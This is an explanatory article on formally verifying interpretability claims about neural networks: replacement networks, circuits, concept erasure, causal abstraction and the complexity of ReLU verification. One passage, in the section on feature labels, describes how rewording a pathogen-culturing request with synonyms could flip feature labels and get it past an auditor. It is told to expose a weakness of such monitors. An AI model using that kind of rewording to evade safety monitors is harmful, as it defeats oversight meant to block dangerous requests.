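# Formal verification of reverse-engineered neural networks: what can be proved about learned representations

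## How networks are reverse-engineered and how they are verified

A neural network is a function defined by a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs on example data are good enough. Nobody writes down the algorithm that the trained network runs. In mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering, researchers try to recover that algorithm by working out which steps turn the input into the output and what the numbers in between stand for. In formal verification, researchers try to prove a precise statement about a network, such as "no input in this range gives an output above 5", for every input that the statement covers.

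Interpretability researchers publish descriptions of networks and support them with experiments, while verification researchers come from the study of software correctness, where the standard is a proof. In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by proving one lemma per instruction and combining the lemmas. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) presents proofs about neural networks as work in the same style. Whether a description of a network's insides can become a theorem, and whether having the description would make proofs about the network easier, depends on fairly concrete details of what each field does.

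### Inside a network

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one entry of a layer's activation vector, together with the weights used to compute it.

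The most important nonlinear function for verification is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. It is linear in either state, so its only nonlinearity is the switch between them. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is made up of layers in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

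Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which runs through the whole depth of the network. This running vector is the residual stream: each part of the network reads it and adds something to it. Attention sublayers move information between tokens, by adding to one token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens. MLP sublayers work on each token separately. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update in block $k$ as

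$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k),$$

where the columns of $H$ are the residual-stream vectors of the tokens. Since every sublayer only adds, the final vector is a sum of separate contributions, and a researcher can ask of each one what it did. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that still serves as a standard test subject, has 124 million parameters (weights and biases), 12 blocks, and 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector.

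### Features and replacement networks

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: cutting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal, going back a step if the test fails. They warn against guessing the algorithm from how a person would do the task, because the network may do it differently. For instance, some image classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

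Analyzing a network neuron by neuron often works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties of the input than they have neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If each property is absent from most inputs, a network can represent each one with its own direction and little interference. Under this hypothesis, the natural unit of analysis is a feature, a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, and each neuron contributes to many features.

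Researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the original. The best-known replacement network is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

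Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, so only a few features are active for any one input. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for a 768-dimensional residual stream, so it can represent many directions that do not align with individual neurons.

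Sparse autoencoders find features but don't label them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts that activate it, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one described roughly as "words beginning with w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Other features seem much easier to interpret. One that the researchers examined by hand activates almost entirely on apostrophes, and deleting it mainly lowers the score the model gives to "s" as the next token, as expected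 for an apostrophe feature. On average, the features scored well above neurons and other baselines in the early layers, but hardly better in the last layer.

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network. It gives no account of how an MLP computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder for that purpose. The equations have the same form, but $x$ is now the input of an MLP sublayer and the target is that sublayer's output:

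$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

with training loss

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The gain is that connections between features become readable from the weights. Write $d_i$ for the direction that feature $i$ adds to the residual stream, and $e_j$ for the direction that a feature $j$ in a later transcoder reads. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is $z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. Only the factor $z_i(x)$ depends on the input; the dot product is the same for every text. In the same way one can multiply $e_j$ by the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and see which would activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests a detector for Polish surnames, and the researchers got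 there without running any text. (A third variety of replacement network, the crosscoder, can read from and reconstruct several layers at once.)

None of these stand-ins is exact. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. How well findings about a replacement network apply to the original depends on faithfulness, meaning how closely the replacement matches what the original computes. The premise that neurons are the wrong unit is also less certain now. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

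### Circuits and patching

Besides identifying features, an interpretation has to explain how they work together. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the network as a graph whose nodes may be neurons, attention heads or larger components, depending on the level of detail the researcher wants. A circuit is a subgraph thought to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test this by patching, or overwriting, the activations of everything outside the circuit with zeros, average values or values from other inputs, while the circuit keeps running. If the output barely changes, the circuit seems to be enough for the behaviour.

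Researchers can also patch a model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model the text "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which "Bob" would naturally complete. They ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded its feature activations at one layer, and copied a few of them into the run on the first sentence. They then measured how close the predictions came to those for the second sentence. Copying a few sparse features brought them closer than copying the same number of principal components, which are directions found by a standard statistical method. This is decent evidence that those features encode the name, but the test covered only 50 sentences of one pattern.

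### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification. The specification has a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, usually in the form of a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of unsafe outputs. For a network $\Phi$, the verifier must establish that

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \Phi(x) \notin \mathcal{S}.$$

Albarghouthi points out that most of the tasks people train networks on cannot be fully specified. For example, no one can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. But partial specifications are still possible. A specification for an aircraft collision-avoidance network might require a right turn whenever an intruder approaches from the left. One for an image classifier might require that every image within 0.1 of a given photograph in every pixel gets the same label as the photograph. This second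 kind of property, called robustness, covers infinitely many images, so it cannot be checked by running the network on each one.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies anything false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves that the property holds or finds a counterexample. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" when their approximations are too coarse. Researchers in the field value soundness most. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual contest awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict.

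The robustness property above is local: it concerns one photograph and its near neighbours, and a thousand such certificates leave the next photograph open. A global property covers the whole input distribution. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim at theorems of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, \mathcal{M}(t))] \ge b,$$

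where $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $t$ an input drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $l$ its correct label and $f$ a score such as accuracy. In words, the network's average score is at least $b$. This is closer to what people mean when they say a network works, and much harder to prove for a network of any size.

### Intervals and cases

The least computationally demanding way to reason about infinitely many inputs at once is to propagate intervals through the network. This method gives each input a lower and an upper limit, then computes limits for each neuron in turn. For a weighted sum, the lower limit is the sum of the smallest possible values of the terms, and the upper limit is the sum of the largest. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to the limits of its input gives the limits of its output. The resulting interval always contains the true range, so the method is sound,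 and it takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

Take a network with one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, two ReLU neurons, and output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The input of the first neuron lies in $[-1, 1]$, so its output lies in $[0, 1]$. The same goes for the second neuron, since $-x$ also ranges over $[-1, 1]$. Adding the two intervals gives $y \in [0, 2]$. If the specification were "$y$ never exceeds 1.5", a verifier using intervals alone would return "unknown".

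We can split on the sign of $x$. If $x \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y = x$, which lies in $[0, 1]$. If $x \le 0$, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y = -x$, which also lies in $[0, 1]$. These cases cover every input, so the true range is $[0, 1]$ and the specification holds.

The interval calculation went wrong at the addition. An output of $y = 2$ would require $x = 1$ for the first neuron and $x = -1$ for the second. Intervals store a range for each neuron but no relation between neurons, so the sum treats the two terms as independent, even though one is zero whenever the other is not. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example, a network that computes $x + (-x)$. Its output is always 0, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ intervals give $[-1, 1]$.

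Richer approximations keep some of the relations between quantities. Zonotopes, which Ladner and Althoff use, store each quantity as a linear expression in shared variables plus an error. On $[-1, 1]$, the standard zonotope rule replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $0.5x + 0.25$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $-0.5x + 0.25$, each with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. The $x$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $0.5 \pm 0.5$, which is the exact range, without any splitting. That is partly luck, since for the difference $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, the zonotope gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$ while plain intervals give the correct $[-1, 1]$. Each approximation discards some information, and whether that information matters depends on the network.

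Splitting avoids this limitation for ReLU networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier based on the fact that fixing every ReLU as active or inactive leaves a purely linear problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Each neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so $n$ such neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases, and 30 can produce more than a billion. Some combinations never occur. The example has four possible combinations, but the sign of $x$ determines the state of both neurons, so only two need checking. In a large network, a verifier has to compute such dependencies, and since the general problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

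Practical verifiers are designed to split as few neurons as possible. A neuron whose input interval lies wholly above or wholly below zero needs no split. For the rest, the verifier computes a bound and stops if it proves the property. Otherwise, it splits one more neuron and repeats the process on each half. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this scheme, called branch and bound, as the basis of most modern verifiers. Loose intervals in an early layer widen the intervals in later layers, so more of them straddle zero and more neurons may need to be split.

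α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines branch and bound with a refined form of bound propagation that runs on graphics processors. The contest's networks include collision-avoidance controllers with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, small vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters, and an image classifier with 138 million, slightly more than GPT-2. A large parameter count alone therefore does not rule out verification. The size of the input region and the number of neurons that can switch within it matter at least as much, and a specification about all English sentences covers a much larger region than one about the neighbourhood of a photograph.

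### What each field lacks

Suppose someone tests the two-neuron network on a million random values of $x$ and the output never exceeds 1. This is good evidence that it never can, but not a proof. Interval propagation gives a proof, but only of the limit 2. Interpretability research mostly relies on sampling rather than proof. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, patching on one input may show that a Polish-surname feature causes a later feature to fire, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature fires every time the Polish-surname feature does. Hadad and colleagues point out that a circuit that agrees with the full network on a finite set of inputs can stop agreeing when those inputs change slightly. Ladner and Althoff note that researchers usually measure the faithfulness of replacement networks on ordinary text, which gives no guarantee about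 text that someone has chosen to mislead.

Verification methods are general. They work from the weights and the architecture and make little use of what a particular network has learned. Gross and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why global proofs take so much computation. In the toy example, a person who has worked out that the network computes the absolute value of $x$ knows to split on the sign of $x$ and that two cases are enough. Gross and colleagues applied the same idea to small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The checking procedure in such a proof is sound whatever the interpretation, so a mistaken interpretation leads to a weak bound and never to a false theorem. The strength of the bound is therefore also a test of the interpretation.

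## Which claims about a representation can be stated as theorems

Gross and colleagues aim to prove a lower bound on average performance, $\mathbb{E}[f] \ge b$. The theorem does not mention a representation, because the interpretation is used only in the proof. A theorem about the internals has to include them in its statement, and researchers have found several ways to do this. Some give a verifier an ordinary inequality to check, while others require a decision about what an activation means, which is harder.

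### Circuits, replacement networks and features

For a circuit, the obvious claim is that it stays close to the whole network. Write $f_G(x)$ for the network's output, and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ for the circuit's output with the values $\alpha$ patched in outside it. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust over a region $\mathcal{Z}$ if

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\|_p \le \delta.$$

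Here the input varies and $\alpha$ is one fixed choice, such as all zeros. A circuit could pass because zeros happen to suit it, so they also define a patching-robust circuit. In that definition the input is a fixed example $x_j$, and the patched values range over everything that the rest of the network can produce on inputs from $\mathcal{Z}$, a set written $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$:

$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z}): \quad \|f_C(x_j \mid \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\|_p \le \delta.$$

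Neither theorem identifies a unique circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs and six components, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. Here $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which is 1 when its two arguments differ. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$. The repeated terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$. The first component alone gives this output on every input, and the second and fourth together do too, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no components, and both match the network with $\delta = 0$. A proof of this kind shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out another circuit in the network that also produces it.

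For a replacement network, the comparison is with the layer it imitates. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to its MLP on a set $\mathcal{H}_k$ of activation vectors if

$$\forall H \in \mathcal{H}_k: \quad \|\mathrm{MLP}_k(H) - \mathrm{TC}_k(H)\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

which means that no coordinate of the output is off by more than $\delta$. For a sparse autoencoder, $H$ itself takes the place of $\mathrm{MLP}_k(H)$. The set $\mathcal{H}_k$ is meant to include the activations that rewordings of a sentence would produce. They count the replacement as faithful if $\delta$ is "sufficiently small", so the threshold is up to the user.

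An auditor who reads features may care less about reconstruction error than about whether the features stay on. For a set $S$ of named features and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of altered inputs, that is

$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{X},\ \forall i \in S: \quad z_i(x') > 0.$$

Ladner and Althoff bound something looser, the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the change. With $A(x)$ for the top 20 on input $x$, they look for a certified $\underline{J}$ such that

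$$\frac{|A(x) \cap A(x')|}{|A(x) \cup A(x')|} \ge \underline{J} \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{X}.$$

If 10 of the 20 survive, this ratio is 10/30, or a third. They point out that the bound means little by itself. A replacement network with huge biases on a few harmless features would activate those features on every input and score a perfect 1, regardless of what the model computed. A theorem about stable features therefore needs a $\delta$-equivalence theorem alongside it. A low overlap is also ambiguous, because the model itself may treat the reworded sentence differently.

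### Proving that a concept is absent

All of these statements compare activations with other activations. Concept erasure also involves a label $Z$ for each input that comes from outside the network, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers erase a concept from a model's activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, or to stop the model from using the concept. To prove that the erasure worked, they need to define what it means for the concept to be absent from the activations.

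Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define it relative to a class of predictors: the concept is absent if no predictor in the class does better than one that ignores the activations. For linear predictors, $\eta(x) = b + Ux$, they call this linear guardedness, and they prove an exact condition for it. Let $X$ be the activation vector and let every class have nonzero probability. Then no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any nonnegative convex loss, if and only if

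$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

In words, all the class means coincide. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every class indicator.

One direction of the proof takes two steps. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group of points is at least the loss at the group's average prediction (Jensen's inequality). Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for class $i$ is $b + U\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$, and if the means coincide this is the same vector for every class. Hence

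$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + UX, Z)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + U\,\mathbb{E}[X], Z)].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor, so using $X$ does not lower the loss. For the converse, Belrose and colleagues take cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and differentiate it at the best constant predictor. The derivative with respect to $U$ is zero only if the class means are equal, so if they differ, some small nonzero $U$ lowers the loss.

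In a small example, four activation vectors are equally likely. Class A contains $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1, 1)$, and class B contains $(1, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, -1)$. The class means are $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$, and a linear predictor that uses the third coordinate classifies all four correctly. Setting that coordinate to its overall average, 0, erases the difference, and both means become $(0,0,0)$. If the target is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the loss is squared error, the best constant prediction is ½, with an expected loss of ¼. The predictor $\tfrac12 + w(x_1 + x_2)$ has an expected loss of $\tfrac14 + 2w^2$, so any nonzero $w$ increases the loss. The theorem guarantees that no other linear predictor does better than the constant either.

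The class is still easy to recover, because the product $x_1 x_2$ is 1 throughout class A and −1 throughout class B. A ReLU layer can also recover it. The two-neuron absolute-value network from the previous section, applied to $x_1 + x_2$, outputs 2 for class A and 0 for class B, and the next MLP in a model could do the same. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can stop a general nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

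"No linear classifier beats a constant guess" is also slightly too strong, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the example, the rule "A if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, otherwise B" is right on three of the four vectors, while a constant guess is right on two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. If the scores in the first class are −3, 1, 1 and 1, and those in the second are all 0, the class means are equal but the AUROC is 0.75. The paper also separates guardedness over a whole dataset from guardedness within each group of inputs that share a task label. This distinction matters in the example, where the second coordinate alone determines the class among the vectors with $x_1 = 1$.

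In the example it was obvious what to delete, since the three coordinates were uncorrelated. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, handles the general case with the formula

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all affine maps that equalise the class means, this one moves the activations least in mean squared distance. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it reduced the rank of the activations by only 17, while an earlier iterative method reduced it by 360 and still left the tags partly predictable.

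Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's encodings of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then guess gender no better than chance, while accuracy at guessing profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased part of speech at the input of every block of LLaMA 7B, which raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly encoded part of speech. Strictly, the condition holds for the distribution that the means and covariances describe, and in practice these are computed from a finite sample.

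SPLINCE, a later method, meets LEACE's covariance condition while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both methods from a more general score for how strongly a concept is present. The covariance version of this score is zero exactly when LEACE's condition holds.

### When a network implements an algorithm

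Interpretability researchers often want to claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, which goes beyond claiming that a concept is present or absent. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines this claim by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value.

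An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, with a map from the group's activations to the variable's values. Neurons may be left over. Together these maps give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network $\mathcal{L}$ to states of the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

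$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the state that the model settles into. It must make no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

The worked example from Geiger and colleagues is a task with four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The natural algorithm computes $Y_1$ (whether the first pair matches), then $Y_2$ (whether the second does), then whether $Y_1 = Y_2$. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons correspond to $Y_1$ and four to $Y_2$. On the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. An interchange intervention copies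 the values of the four $Y_1$ neurons into this run from a run on a source input, here one whose first pair is square, triangle. The algorithm with $Y_1$ switched to False would answer True, and so does the network. There are $3^4 = 81$ inputs, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways to combine a base input with one source and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to combine it with two. A program can check them all, and that check proves that this network matches the algorithm under these interventions.

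Larger networks have too many possible interventions to enumerate, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat this as one case of approximate abstraction, in which the user chooses a similarity measure, a distribution over interventions and a summary statistic. Sampling can estimate the statistic if it is an average. If it is the largest discrepancy, as in an earlier definition they discuss, the claim is about the worst case, and sampling can refute it but not prove it.

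The definition leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of map. For example, a second network might copy the four shapes in its first layer and compare them only in later layers. We can align $Y_1$ with the copies of the first two shapes, using a map that sends matching copies to True and the rest to False. Every interchange intervention still gives the right result, because copying a mismatched pair from another run gives the later layers a mismatched pair to compare. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of this network too, even though the map does the comparing and the neurons aligned with $Y_1$ only hold copies. We learn less about the activations from such a theorem when the map can compute more. Geiger and colleagues still deliberately allow flexible maps, including nonlinear ones, because they worry that assuming linear representations would rule out meaningful structure.

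Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start from program analysis instead. They split the network $t$ and the proposed algorithm $h$ into the same number of steps. For each step $i$ the analyst supplies a function $\alpha_i$ that reads symbols off the activations, and a function $\gamma_i$ that turns symbols back into activations. Writing $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ steps and $t_{>i}$ for the rest, two of their four axioms are

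$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The first axiom requires the algorithm to predict the network's intermediate states. The second requires the network to still give its usual output when the algorithm replaces its first $i$ steps. The other two axioms require the same of each step separately. Good scores on separate steps are not enough, because errors can add up. If 20 steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, every input has a step that fails on it.

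Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that they had trained to decide whether small logical formulas can be satisfied. They interpret the first block as parsing the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block as each testing certain assignments of true and false to the five variables. They estimate $\epsilon$ by counting failures on test formulas and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The parsing step matched on all 80,000 test formulas, which gives $\epsilon \approx 0.00004$. For the 34 neurons, they compared two descriptions. Simple "fires if any of these assignments works" rules mispredicted the neurons' states with $\epsilon \approx 0.31$, against 0.18 for more complicated decision trees. Yet the simple rules disturbed the final answer less when the descriptions replaced the real computation (0.003 against 0.013), so a comparison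 of outputs alone would favor the description that predicts the neurons' states less accurately.

These guarantees are statistical and depend on the analyst's choices. Palumbo and colleagues rechecked a well-known interpretation of a network that does modular addition. It matched perfectly when they counted two intermediate states as equal if the states had the same effect downstream. When they instead compared the second step's values after rounding to one decimal place, $\epsilon$ was 1, the worst possible score.

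### Features and their labels

A verifier can work with the claim "Feature 4,012 stays above zero on this set of inputs" because it is an inequality about activations. To state "Feature 4,012 represents deception" as a theorem, someone would have to supply a function that returns whether deception is present for any input or any state of the network, and there is no agreed function of that kind. In concept erasure, the labels serve as this function. The part-of-speech labels used for LLaMA came from spaCy, an automatic tagger, so the theorem is about the words that spaCy tags as nouns, which are probably close enough to the actual nouns.

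Theorems also do not cover the automatically generated descriptions used to label a replacement network's features. Ladner and Althoff give an example of how these labels could mislead an auditor. A request about culturing a pathogen activates features with labels about pathogens, so the auditor would block it. After a small change of synonyms, the most strongly activated features have labels about workplace culture, and the same auditor would let the request through. A certified overlap bound could rule out such a switch for a given set of rewordings, but it could not establish that the pathogen label was correct.

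One response is to get the meanings from a second model. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, which maps images and captions into one shared space. They average CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction for "metallic". They then fit an affine map, $z = Mw + d$, from the internal vectors $w$ of an image classifier, ResNet18, to CLIP's space. A specification in their language might be

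$$\mathrm{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

meaning that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the image's vector is more similar to the wheels direction than to the ears direction. With $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the two directions, the comparison is

$$\frac{z \cdot q_1}{\|q_1\|} > \frac{z \cdot q_2}{\|q_2\|},$$

because the length of $z$ cancels from both sides. This is linear in $w$. The classifier's last layer is linear too, so a standard solver needed at most a few seconds per specification.

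Verification is fast because it leaves out most of the network. Mangal and colleagues prove that checking a specification on a set of images is equivalent to checking the final layer on the internal vectors of those images. They then approximate those vectors by a box that runs, in each of 512 dimensions, from the smallest to the largest value seen in the data. Such a box contains many combinations of values that no image produces, and the solver found violations for many specifications. Smaller boxes gave smaller violations, but the few boxes where every specification held had shrunk to a single point. The proofs are also sound only relative to how CLIP represents wheels and ears, and to a map that accounts for about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors on test images. The team checked that the expected comparisons usually held on test images, which is evidence from sampling rather than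 proof. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reuses the method for concept directions to explain what vision models do.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) take the specification from the network itself. They argue that robustness certificates around training images never reach the test images, because two handwritten images of the same digit differ by much more than 0.05 per pixel, then the largest change in the verification contest's benchmarks. They instead list the neurons that are active on nearly all training images of a digit and those that are inactive on nearly all of them. This list is an activation pattern, and the theorem to prove is that the network assigns that digit to every input that follows the pattern.

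A verifier proved this for the digit 1 over the entire input space of a network with four layers of 256 neurons, using a pattern made up of the neurons that agree on at least 99% of the training images. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The verifier also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. If the pattern includes only neurons that agree on every training image, it covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but some inputs follow two digits' patterns at once. The equivalent pattern for 0 covers 967 of 980 zeros, along with 20 images of other digits.

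Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it is closer to a definition of what this network treats as a 1. The proof connects some of the network's neurons to its output, and the count of test images is the only evidence connecting either of them to handwriting. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that constrain as few neurons as possible, which makes them more general but ties them no more closely to the outside world. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from existing reference algorithms, for networks that do jobs inside computer systems. These specifications can carry over to other networks, and an engineer can check them against knowledge of the task. However, this method needs a reference algorithm, and it is hard to see what that would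 be for a concept like deception.

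## Why verification is hard in the worst case

Even with a written specification, a verifier still has to prove that the network meets it. Complexity theorists study how the computation a problem needs grows with its size, and their results for neural networks are mostly discouraging. These results concern the worst case, the hardest network of a given size, which may look nothing like the networks that training produces.

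### A logical formula as a network

The best-known theorem, in the appendix of *Reluplex*, states that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input to a ReLU network gives an output in a given set. This means that if such an input exists, there is short evidence for it that anyone can check quickly. It also means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

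The proof translates a member of that family, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The original proof was flawed because the part of the network meant to force the inputs close to 0 or 1 also let through everything in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) and showed that a single hidden layer is enough.

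In their one-layer construction, each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes one ReLU. For "A or B or not C" this is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c))$, which is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if all three are false. Two more ReLUs per variable compute $|x_i - \tfrac12|$, just as two ReLUs computed $|x|$ in the earlier toy network. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the output is

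$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \ell_{j1} - \ell_{j2} - \ell_{j3}),$$

where each $\ell$ is $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one. A term in the first sum is at most ½, and equals ½ only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum can only lower the output. So the output reaches $n/2$ if and only if the inputs spell out an assignment that makes every clause true.

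For instance, the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D) gives a network with 11 ReLUs and a target of 2. Setting B and C to true and the others to false gives an output of exactly 2. Changing C to false makes the third clause fail, and the output drops to 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether $N(x)$ stays below $n/2$ could therefore decide 3-SAT quickly.

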